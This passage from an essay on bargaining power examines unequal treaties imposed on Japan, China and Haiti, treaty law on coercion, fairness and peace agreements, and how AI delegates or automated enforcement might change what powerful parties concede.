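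Japan's treaty with Russia, signed in February 1855, three years before Harris's, shows what Japan could get when the other side was weak. An earthquake had wrecked the Russian envoy's ship, leaving his mission dependent on its Japanese hosts. The treaty made extraterritoriality reciprocal, so Japanese subjects in Russia would have had the same privilege as Russians in Japan.

Japan could ask for revision of its treaties from 1872, but it didn't get a treaty with Britain abolishing the consular courts until 1894. That treaty, which came into force in 1899, still limited Japan's control over its tariff, but either side could end it after twelve years by giving a year's notice. Japan gave notice in July 1910 to Britain and to others among the 13 countries with which it had such treaties. If no new treaty followed, Japan would set its own duties, which its foreign minister expected to be three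 to five times as high on some British goods. British manufacturers protested, but Britain already let most Japanese goods in duty-free, so it had no tariff cut to offer in exchange. The treaty of April 1911 recognised Japan's right to set its own tariff, with some concessions for Britain, by then an ally.

The expiry date helped Japan because Japan's position had improved by then. Japan was still willing to impose unequal treaties on others. It imposed one on Korea in 1876 and annexed the country in 1910.

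### Why one concession led to others

Most-favoured-nation clauses extended each new concession to every power, but when one power gave up a privilege, the others kept theirs. In 1873 Italy was ready to accept Japanese jurisdiction over some of its citizens so that they could reach the silk markets inland, but the other powers pressed it to withdraw. When Japan offered Americans similar terms in 1878, the other powers warned that they would claim the same access without accepting Japanese courts.

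Suppose Japan has treaties with five powers, including Italy. Japan loses 4 by admitting one power's merchants to the interior and gains 6 from the right to try them in its own courts. A deal with Italy alone would leave Japan 2 ahead. If the other four powers can claim the same access without giving anything in return, Japan loses 20 and gains only 6, so it won't make the offer. Japan and Italy then miss a deal that would have benefited both.

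Japan's negotiators went to Britain first in both rounds because its agreement mattered most, and they expected the other powers to follow once Britain had signed.

Companies put similar clauses in supply contracts. If all ten of a supplier's customers have such a clause, the supplier can't give a struggling customer a discount of 5 without giving the same to the other nine, for a total of 50, so it refuses. At present the supplier may be able to offer the discount quietly, but it couldn't if every customer had a delegate that could check its other prices. One large customer's insistence on the clause would then make it harder for the others to get discounts.

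### Haiti, 1825

Haiti had won its independence in 1804 through a revolution by enslaved people, but no state recognised it and France still called it a colony. In 1825 Charles X of France offered independence in exchange for 150 million francs and lower duties on French goods. The money would compensate French planters for lost property, including the people they had enslaved. President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted with French warships offshore. Refusal would have meant continued isolation and perhaps a blockade or an invasion.

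Boyer's government had been willing to pay something. *A Debt of Dishonor* (Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues, 2022) reports that Haitian leaders had suggested an indemnity themselves, and that Boyer sent two envoys to France in 1824 to discuss one. Some accounts put their offer at 100 million francs, while others maintain that Haiti never offered more than 80 million. France had refused to give up its claim throughout the earlier talks, so even these lower figures weren't amounts Haiti would have paid freely. The gap of 50 to 70 million francs between the offers and the final indemnity therefore doesn't capture the full effect of French coercion. The northern ruler Henri Christophe, who died in 1820, had rejected any payment, and his government asked how people who had freed themselves could owe money for their own persons.

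The economist Thomas Piketty puts the indemnity at about three times Haiti's annual output. Haiti had to borrow from French banks to make the first payment and soon fell behind. In 1838 France reduced the remaining debt to 60 million francs and explicitly recognised Haiti as a state. Haiti finished paying the indemnity in the 1880s, but well into the twentieth century it was still repaying later loans that resulted from this borrowing. Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that the lasting economic cost was probably several times Haiti's output in 2018.

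In April 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that the indemnity had been unjust but did not directly address Haiti's demand for reparations (AP, 2025). On 3 December 2026, the French National Assembly voted 134–0, with 49 abstentions, for a bill that would set up a body to examine what France owes Haiti. HaitiLibre cautions that the bill creates no right to payment and may fail in the Senate. Haiti's case shows that a dispute over repayment can last two centuries even when the agreement itself ends within a few decades.

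### What changed the terms

In each case the disagreement point had moved by the time the stronger side gave way:

| Country | If talks had failed at the start | If talks had failed when the terms changed |
|---|---|---|
| China | More war, with British forces already at Nanjing | In 1943, the powers would have kept courts they could hardly use and offended an ally |
| Japan | The naval attack that its officials feared | In 1911, Japan would have set its own tariff |
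| Haiti | Isolation, and perhaps blockade or invasion | In 1838, France would have held a debt that Haiti couldn't pay |

Military power explains only part of this. Kayaoglu (2007), in *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty*, argues that Western states gave up their courts in a foreign country once that country had built a working state legal system. The dates in Japan support this. In July 1894, Britain agreed to give up its courts there, after Japan had adopted European-style legal codes but before it had defeated either China or Russia. Japan gained control of its tariffs only after both victories, and after it had secured the right to end the treaty. Legal reform may therefore have been enough to remove the foreign courts, which the powers justified by pointing to Japanese law that had once allowed torture, but it gave British cotton manufacturers no reason to accept higher duties.

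In China, the change in the powers' interests seems to have mattered more than legal reform, at least for the timing. China had been reforming its laws for decades, but Britain and the United States gave up extraterritoriality only after they became its wartime allies.

Small countries also held privileges that they couldn't have won alone. In 1905 a bomb meant for the Ottoman sultan killed 26 people. An Ottoman court sentenced to death a Belgian who had confessed to planting it. Belgium insisted that only a Belgian consular court could try a Belgian, and the Ottoman government eventually released him. Kayaoglu points out that power alone can't explain why Belgium had such rights while Western states never imposed extraterritoriality on Latin American countries that were also weak. Shared ideas about which states counted as "civilised" also determined who could demand what. Nash's threat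 point doesn't account for such ideas, although they affect which threats other states will support or tolerate.

### When coercion makes a treaty void

When these treaties were signed, international law generally allowed states to make war and impose terms on the loser. The United Nations Charter of 1945 banned the threat or use of force except in narrow circumstances, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) made treaties void if they were obtained by such unlawful threats or force.

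Under Article 51 of the convention, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening the state's representative personally. The usual example is Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president, whom Hitler and Göring bullied through a night in Berlin in 1939 until he signed his country over. An AI delegate has no family to threaten and doesn't need sleep, so this rule might matter less if AI delegates negotiated treaties, though the leaders who instruct them could still be threatened.

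Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force against the other state in violation of the UN Charter's principles. This applies to the whole treaty, not only its worst clauses, and the coerced state can still object after complying for years. The convention separately allows for obligations that lawful measures may impose on an aggressor.

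These rules don't apply to the settlements of 1825 or 1842, because the convention covers only treaties made after it came into force for the states concerned, and lawyers normally judge older treaties by the law of their time. Oosterlinck and colleagues still think Haiti has a plausible legal claim, partly because people in both countries questioned the debt's legality from the start. They expect serious obstacles and accept that France might win.

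A treaty that was valid when signed can become unreasonable later. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. The article doesn't apply to treaties that fix a boundary, or to a change the state caused by its own breach. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument from Iceland in 1973 and from Hungary in 1997. A state that accepted 30 out of 100 when it was weak, and could now win 50, would almost certainly fail too, because only its bargaining position would have changed, not its obligations.

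States never settled whether economic pressure should count as force. At the conference that drafted the convention, nineteen countries from Asia, Africa and Latin America proposed that it should. Western governments objected that the idea was too vague and would put many ordinary treaties in doubt. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the conference instead adopted a declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion. The declaration isn't binding in the way Article 52 is.

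The bargaining model gives no reason to treat military and economic pressure differently. In the earlier example, a threat raised one side's share from 50 to 65. That side would get the same 65 whether it threatened a bombardment or an equally damaging trade embargo, but Article 52 would void only the treaty won by threatening bombardment. Extending the rule to embargoes is difficult because states are normally free not to trade, and nearly every trade negotiation includes some threat to walk away. Ferguson defines coercion as a threat to do something impermissible, but applying that definition would first require agreement on which embargoes are permissible.

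### Could better negotiators have got fairer terms?

The human negotiators were not always loyal or skilled. In 1854 a British admiral, James Stirling, made a treaty with Japan without the Foreign Office's authority or knowledge, and poor interpreters left it full of ambiguities. The 1858 treaty let foreigners export Japanese coins at a time when gold was worth five to ten times as much as silver in Japan and about fifteen times as much elsewhere. A merchant could exchange silver for Japanese gold and sell it abroad for one and a half to three times the price, an opportunity that a competent AI delegate would surely have noticed.

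A loyal AI delegate might also have warned China about the most-favoured-nation clause, which would give Britain every later concession China made to other powers. Chinese governments had long let foreign traders live under their own laws, a practice that American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality China* traces to Arab merchants in the ninth century. The officials who accepted consular courts may therefore have thought they were conceding little, and may not have foreseen dozens of foreign courts or the effect of the clause.

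Better advice could have saved China and Haiti much money and trouble. But it would not have removed British forces from Nanjing, and Haiti's leaders fully understood what France was demanding.

### Settlements that ended differently

These cases are famous partly because they were bad, and China and Japan are also unusual in having negotiated their way out. Kayaoglu lists 16 places where Britain once had extraterritorial courts. The system ended through negotiation in five of them, including China and Japan, and in the other eleven when an outside power occupied the country or made it a protectorate. Someone who studied only the five would overestimate a weak party's chances of improving its terms later.

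Some lopsided settlements also prevented something worse. Cortazzi argues that foreign courts in Japan were defensible at first, because if Japan had punished British merchants harshly, Britain might have retaliated and taken away more of Japan's independence. That may well be true, but since the threat came from Britain, it justifies Japan's decision to accept the courts better than it justifies Britain's demand for them.

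Finland is a stronger example. After fighting alongside Germany against the Soviet Union, it accepted an armistice in 1944 that required it to give up about a tenth of its territory and make reparations, which it finished paying in 1952. More than 400,000 people had to leave their homes. But Finland avoided occupation and kept its elected government, and the Soviet Union got a border that stayed peaceful. If Finland's delegate had held out for a fair share, the country could have lost its independence.

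## Whether powerful parties have reason to accept fairer deals

A strong party can sometimes gain by taking less than it could. The Soviet Union could probably have taken more from Finland in 1944, but it would then have had to rule people who resisted. Optimists about AI delegates can argue that a competent delegate would notice such cases, so a landlord's delegate might offer a tenant better terms purely out of loyalty to the landlord.

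### What an unfair deal costs the winner

Suppose the first side, with an alternative of 40, wins the usual 70/30 split but spends 15 a year on lawyers and inspectors to make the other side comply, which leaves it with 55. It would do better with a 60/40 split that the other side honoured voluntarily.

How long the agreement lasts can matter even more. Suppose the 70/30 deal has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing each year and the 60/40 deal has a 5 per cent chance, so they last 5 and 20 years on average. Compared with no deal, the first side gains 30 a year from the 70/30 deal and 20 a year from the 60/40 deal. If it values later years as much as the first, its expected total gain is 150 from the 70/30 deal and 400 from the 60/40 deal. It should then choose the 70/30 deal only if that deal's yearly chance of collapse is below 7.5 per cent.

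A stronger party that doesn't care about the weaker one can still have reason to accept fairer terms if unfair ones make people resist. In 1990 the British government introduced a poll tax to fund local councils, which charged most adults in an area the same amount whatever their income. Besley, Jensen and Persson report in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* that it led to widespread evasion. VoxEU's *Norms of tax compliance*, which discusses their work on 364 local authorities, adds that evasion persisted under the tax that replaced it, when people could no longer expect lax enforcement. Many people thought the poll tax unfair, but evasion can also spread because people see their neighbours getting away with it.

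Research on police and courts finds that people who feel fairly treated are more likely to see the law as legitimate, and that people who see it as legitimate are more likely to obey it. However, this research mostly concerns procedure, such as whether an officer listened and explained a decision. A strong party might get much of the benefit by treating the other side courteously, without offering fairer terms.

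Peace agreements provide evidence on whether fairer terms are better implemented. Such agreements often fail, and *Costly Concessions* (Palik, 2025) cites research showing that half of civil wars recur within five years. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin scored 16 civil-war agreements on how central equality, proportionality, compensation and need were to their terms. Agreements with higher scores were better implemented, with a correlation of 0.56. When they accounted for how difficult each conflict was, the correlation fell to 0.46, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

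That result leaves out Rwanda, whose agreement scored well on justice and then collapsed. Druckman and Albin excluded it because an embattled president had signed under pressure. They also marked down the implementation of El Salvador's agreement, which had a below-average justice score, because the promised reforms hadn't happened. They had reasons for both changes, but both strengthened the result. Without them, the published scores for all 16 agreements give a correlation of about 0.40, which could easily be due to chance. The collapse of Rwanda's agreement also suggests that fair wording does little when a party has signed only to escape pressure.

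Albin and Druckman's later study, *Equality Matters* (2012), found that agreements lasted longer when they rested on equality, but not when they rested on the other principles. Differences in power between the parties didn't explain this. Trust might, since parties who trust each other may find equal terms easier to accept and keep.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Nineteenth-century elites made a large concession when they gave the vote to people who would then tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did this to prevent revolution. They could have offered money instead and kept their power, so the theory also has to explain why money wasn't enough.

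Suppose the poor get 20 a year under elite rule. Taxes and transfers could raise that to 40, and a democracy would do so every year. A revolution would destroy part of the wealth it seized and leave the poor with 30 a year. The poor can revolt in only one year out of ten, perhaps when the economy slumps or a war goes badly. In such a year the elite will promise 40 from then on, but it will have no reason to pay once the danger passes. The promise is worth only about 22 a year on average, so the poor would do better to revolt. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then set the taxes themselves.

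If revolt were possible in seven years out of ten, the transfers would average 34 a year. The poor would prefer that to revolution, so the elite could pay them and stay in sole power. A well-organised opposition can therefore receive transfers without getting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state long before it became a democracy in 1919. Around 1950, under the threat of communist revolt, South Korea redistributed about 50 per cent of its farmland and Taiwan about 25 per cent. Both also became democracies much later.

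British politicians were open about why they extended the vote. In 1831 the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Attempts to extend the vote further failed in the 1850s, when most members of Parliament saw no need. An economic slump followed, and in 1866 there were riots in London's Hyde Park. The reform of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, though the First World War must account for part of the increase.

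Other explanations include changing values, competition between factions of the elite, and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that each probably contributed, especially to votes for women. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the fear-of-revolution explanation more systematically, using revolutions abroad to measure how threatened each European elite would have felt between 1820 and 1938. Each additional revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major suffrage reform. Countries that were ready for reform anyway may have been more exposed to revolutions next door, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that such unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain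 the whole result.

This is good evidence that elites share power when they are afraid, but not that they share it because fair arrangements run more smoothly. The elite's disagreement point had worsened, so it offered better terms. In Aidt and Jensen's model, elites can also use repression, and they extend the vote only if they expect to lose more through repression than under democracy.

### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

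Fear of losing can also lead rivals to share before either has won. Forethought's 2026 paper on locking in agreements uses the United States and China as its main example. During an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, one of them might gain a decisive lead and take nearly everything. While neither knows which it will be, both can gain by agreeing to share, because the agreement insures each against being left with almost nothing.

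Suppose the winner takes 100, the loser gets nothing, and each side's utility is the square root of its share. As in the earlier example with this kind of utility, an even chance of 100 is worth only a sure 25, so each side would gain a great deal from a guaranteed 50. At odds of 90 to 10, the favourite has an average utility of 9 (nine tenths of the square root of 100), which is equivalent to a sure 81, so it won't accept less than that. The other side would accept anything above 1.

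| Odds of winning | Least the favourite will accept | Least the other side will accept | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25 | 25 | 50/50 |
| 60/40 | 36 | 16 | 61/39 |
| 70/30 | 49 | 9 | 72/28 |
| 90/10 | 81 | 1 | 92/8 |

An even split is possible only while the stronger side's chance of winning is below about 71 per cent. Even in that range, Nash's solution follows the odds closely. At odds of 90 to 10, the weaker side gives up a one-in-ten chance of everything for a guaranteed 8 per cent of the total. This protects it from ending up with nothing, but the division is still as unequal as the balance of power.

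The range of possible deals depends on how much the parties dislike risk. In Forethought's example, two governments compete, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so each values an even chance of winning at only 100 units, and a favourite would accept an equal split until its chance of winning reached about 92 per cent. But if governments valued resources in proportion to the amount, a 90 per cent favourite would refuse less than 90 per cent of the resources, and the two sides would gain nothing by making a deal unless the contest itself used up or destroyed resources.

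Forethought shows that, in its model, the gain from a deal shrinks on average the longer the parties wait. In the square-root example, a deal struck while the odds are even is worth 50 more to the two sides together than the gamble, which they value at 25 each. If they wait for news that will make one of them a 90 per cent favourite, only 18 of that gain will remain. A side that is already ahead can still have reason to hold out, so the weaker side may have to offer it a larger share to get it to sign early.

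Both sides must also keep their word. A country that agreed to a 50/50 split and then pulled ahead could take everything by breaking the agreement. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that neither could profit from a single violation and each could retaliate against small ones, but it acknowledges that a decisive technology might be easy to build in secret. A commenter on the paper would rather have the two countries build one AI together, because two blocs might threaten each other or go to war.

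Uncertainty doesn't always lead to fairer terms. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if total resources turn out large and 10 if they turn out small, with even odds. Bob fears the bad outcome and Annie doesn't mind risk, so Bob promises her 30 units in the good case in return for 8 in the bad one. Both prefer this to no deal, but it raises Annie's average from 55 to 66 and lowers Bob's from 55 to 44. Poor people usually have more to fear from a bad outcome, so they would often be in Bob's position.

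Weaker parties are also less likely to be in a contest they could win. Two great powers or two leading AI companies may have similar chances of coming out ahead, but a tenant has no comparable chance of becoming the landlord.

### Trading with people who care about something else

Some powerful people care about more than increasing their own share. Suppose a majority could end a cruel farming practice at a cost of 10, and a minority with much less power values the change at 15. If the two sides split the gain equally, the minority would pay the majority 12.5. If the majority cares a little about animals and values the change at 6, its net cost is 4 and the price falls to 9.5. If it valued the change at more than 10, it would end the practice without being paid.

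Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls such exchanges moral trade and argues that there is a great deal of room for them, especially if AI delegates can search for deals and make them binding. Trade works best between people who want different things. If most people want a pleasant life near home and a minority cares about what happens in distant galaxies, both can get nearly everything they want. Two groups that each want as many resources as possible, for incompatible purposes, have much less to offer each other.

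The powerful may also care more about others as they grow richer, because extra money eventually adds little to their own comfort. Forethought finds this only partly convincing. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish wants, such as owning more than a rival, also never run out.

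Agreements that are easier to reach could raise that 6 per cent. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers things that many people value for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose each of 1,000 rich people values a dollar of poverty relief at one cent. Nobody will give a dollar alone. If all 1,000 agree to give one, each pays a dollar for relief that they value at $10. Their delegates could arrange this even if the poor had no leverage, although each donor would still be tempted to let the others pay.

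Caring about others can also make a party easier to exploit. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob makes concessions. Suppose the two are dividing 100, and carrying out the threat would be as bad as losing 1 for Alice and 30 for Bob. Nash's theory of threats then gives Alice 64.5 and Bob 35.5, rather than an equal split of 50 each. People with strong moral commitments may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat.

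Forethought considers threats serious enough that preventing them may justify large sacrifices. It also warns that moral trade works less well when very few people hold power, because any of them are less likely to care about the right things.

### If AI replaces soldiers and officials

A nineteenth-century ruler needed soldiers who would fire on a crowd and clerks who would collect taxes. If AI could do both jobs, rulers would need less cooperation from the public, just as employers would need less labour. Suppose democracy would cost an elite 200 over the years, while repression would cost 300 because soldiers need wages and may change sides. In Aidt and Jensen's model, the elite would extend the vote, but not if automated police cut the cost of repression to 50. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that never faces a threat of revolt doesn't tax itself or extend the vote.

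Software that lowered the cost of enforcement would also give the stronger side less reason to accept milder terms in everyday agreements. In the example where enforcing a 70/30 split cost 15, cutting that cost to 2 would leave the stronger side with 68, more than the 60 it would get from the milder deal. A government whose software deducted a poll tax from wages would have much less reason to care whether people thought the tax was fair.

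AI may have to replace nearly everyone a ruler depends on before the ruler stops benefiting from fairness, since a ruler who still needs human technicians has to keep them loyal. But the ruler could do that by treating the technicians well and everyone else badly.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that people should hold out for a permanent share of power while they still have leverage, because a promise of future payments is worth less as their chances to revolt become rarer. But in the model, elites can't take the vote back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) allows for coups, and finds that democracy is less likely to survive in very unequal societies, where the rich have more to gain from overthrowing it. A coup carried out by machines wouldn't need the army's cooperation.

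Deals made under uncertainty would last even if human labour were no longer needed, because they depend on a rival's strength. Two leaders with equally powerful AI would still have reason to share rather than risk everything. But their populations would benefit only if the leaders cared about them or still needed them.

Concern for others is the only motive that could lead powerful parties to help people who have nothing left to bargain with. In a rich world, even a little of it could make those people much better off. In the earlier example, workers got 50 of an output of 100. If AI raised output to 10,000 and its owners gave the former workers 6 per cent, the workers would get 600, twelve times as much as before. But the workers could do nothing if the owners later cut their share to 1 per cent.
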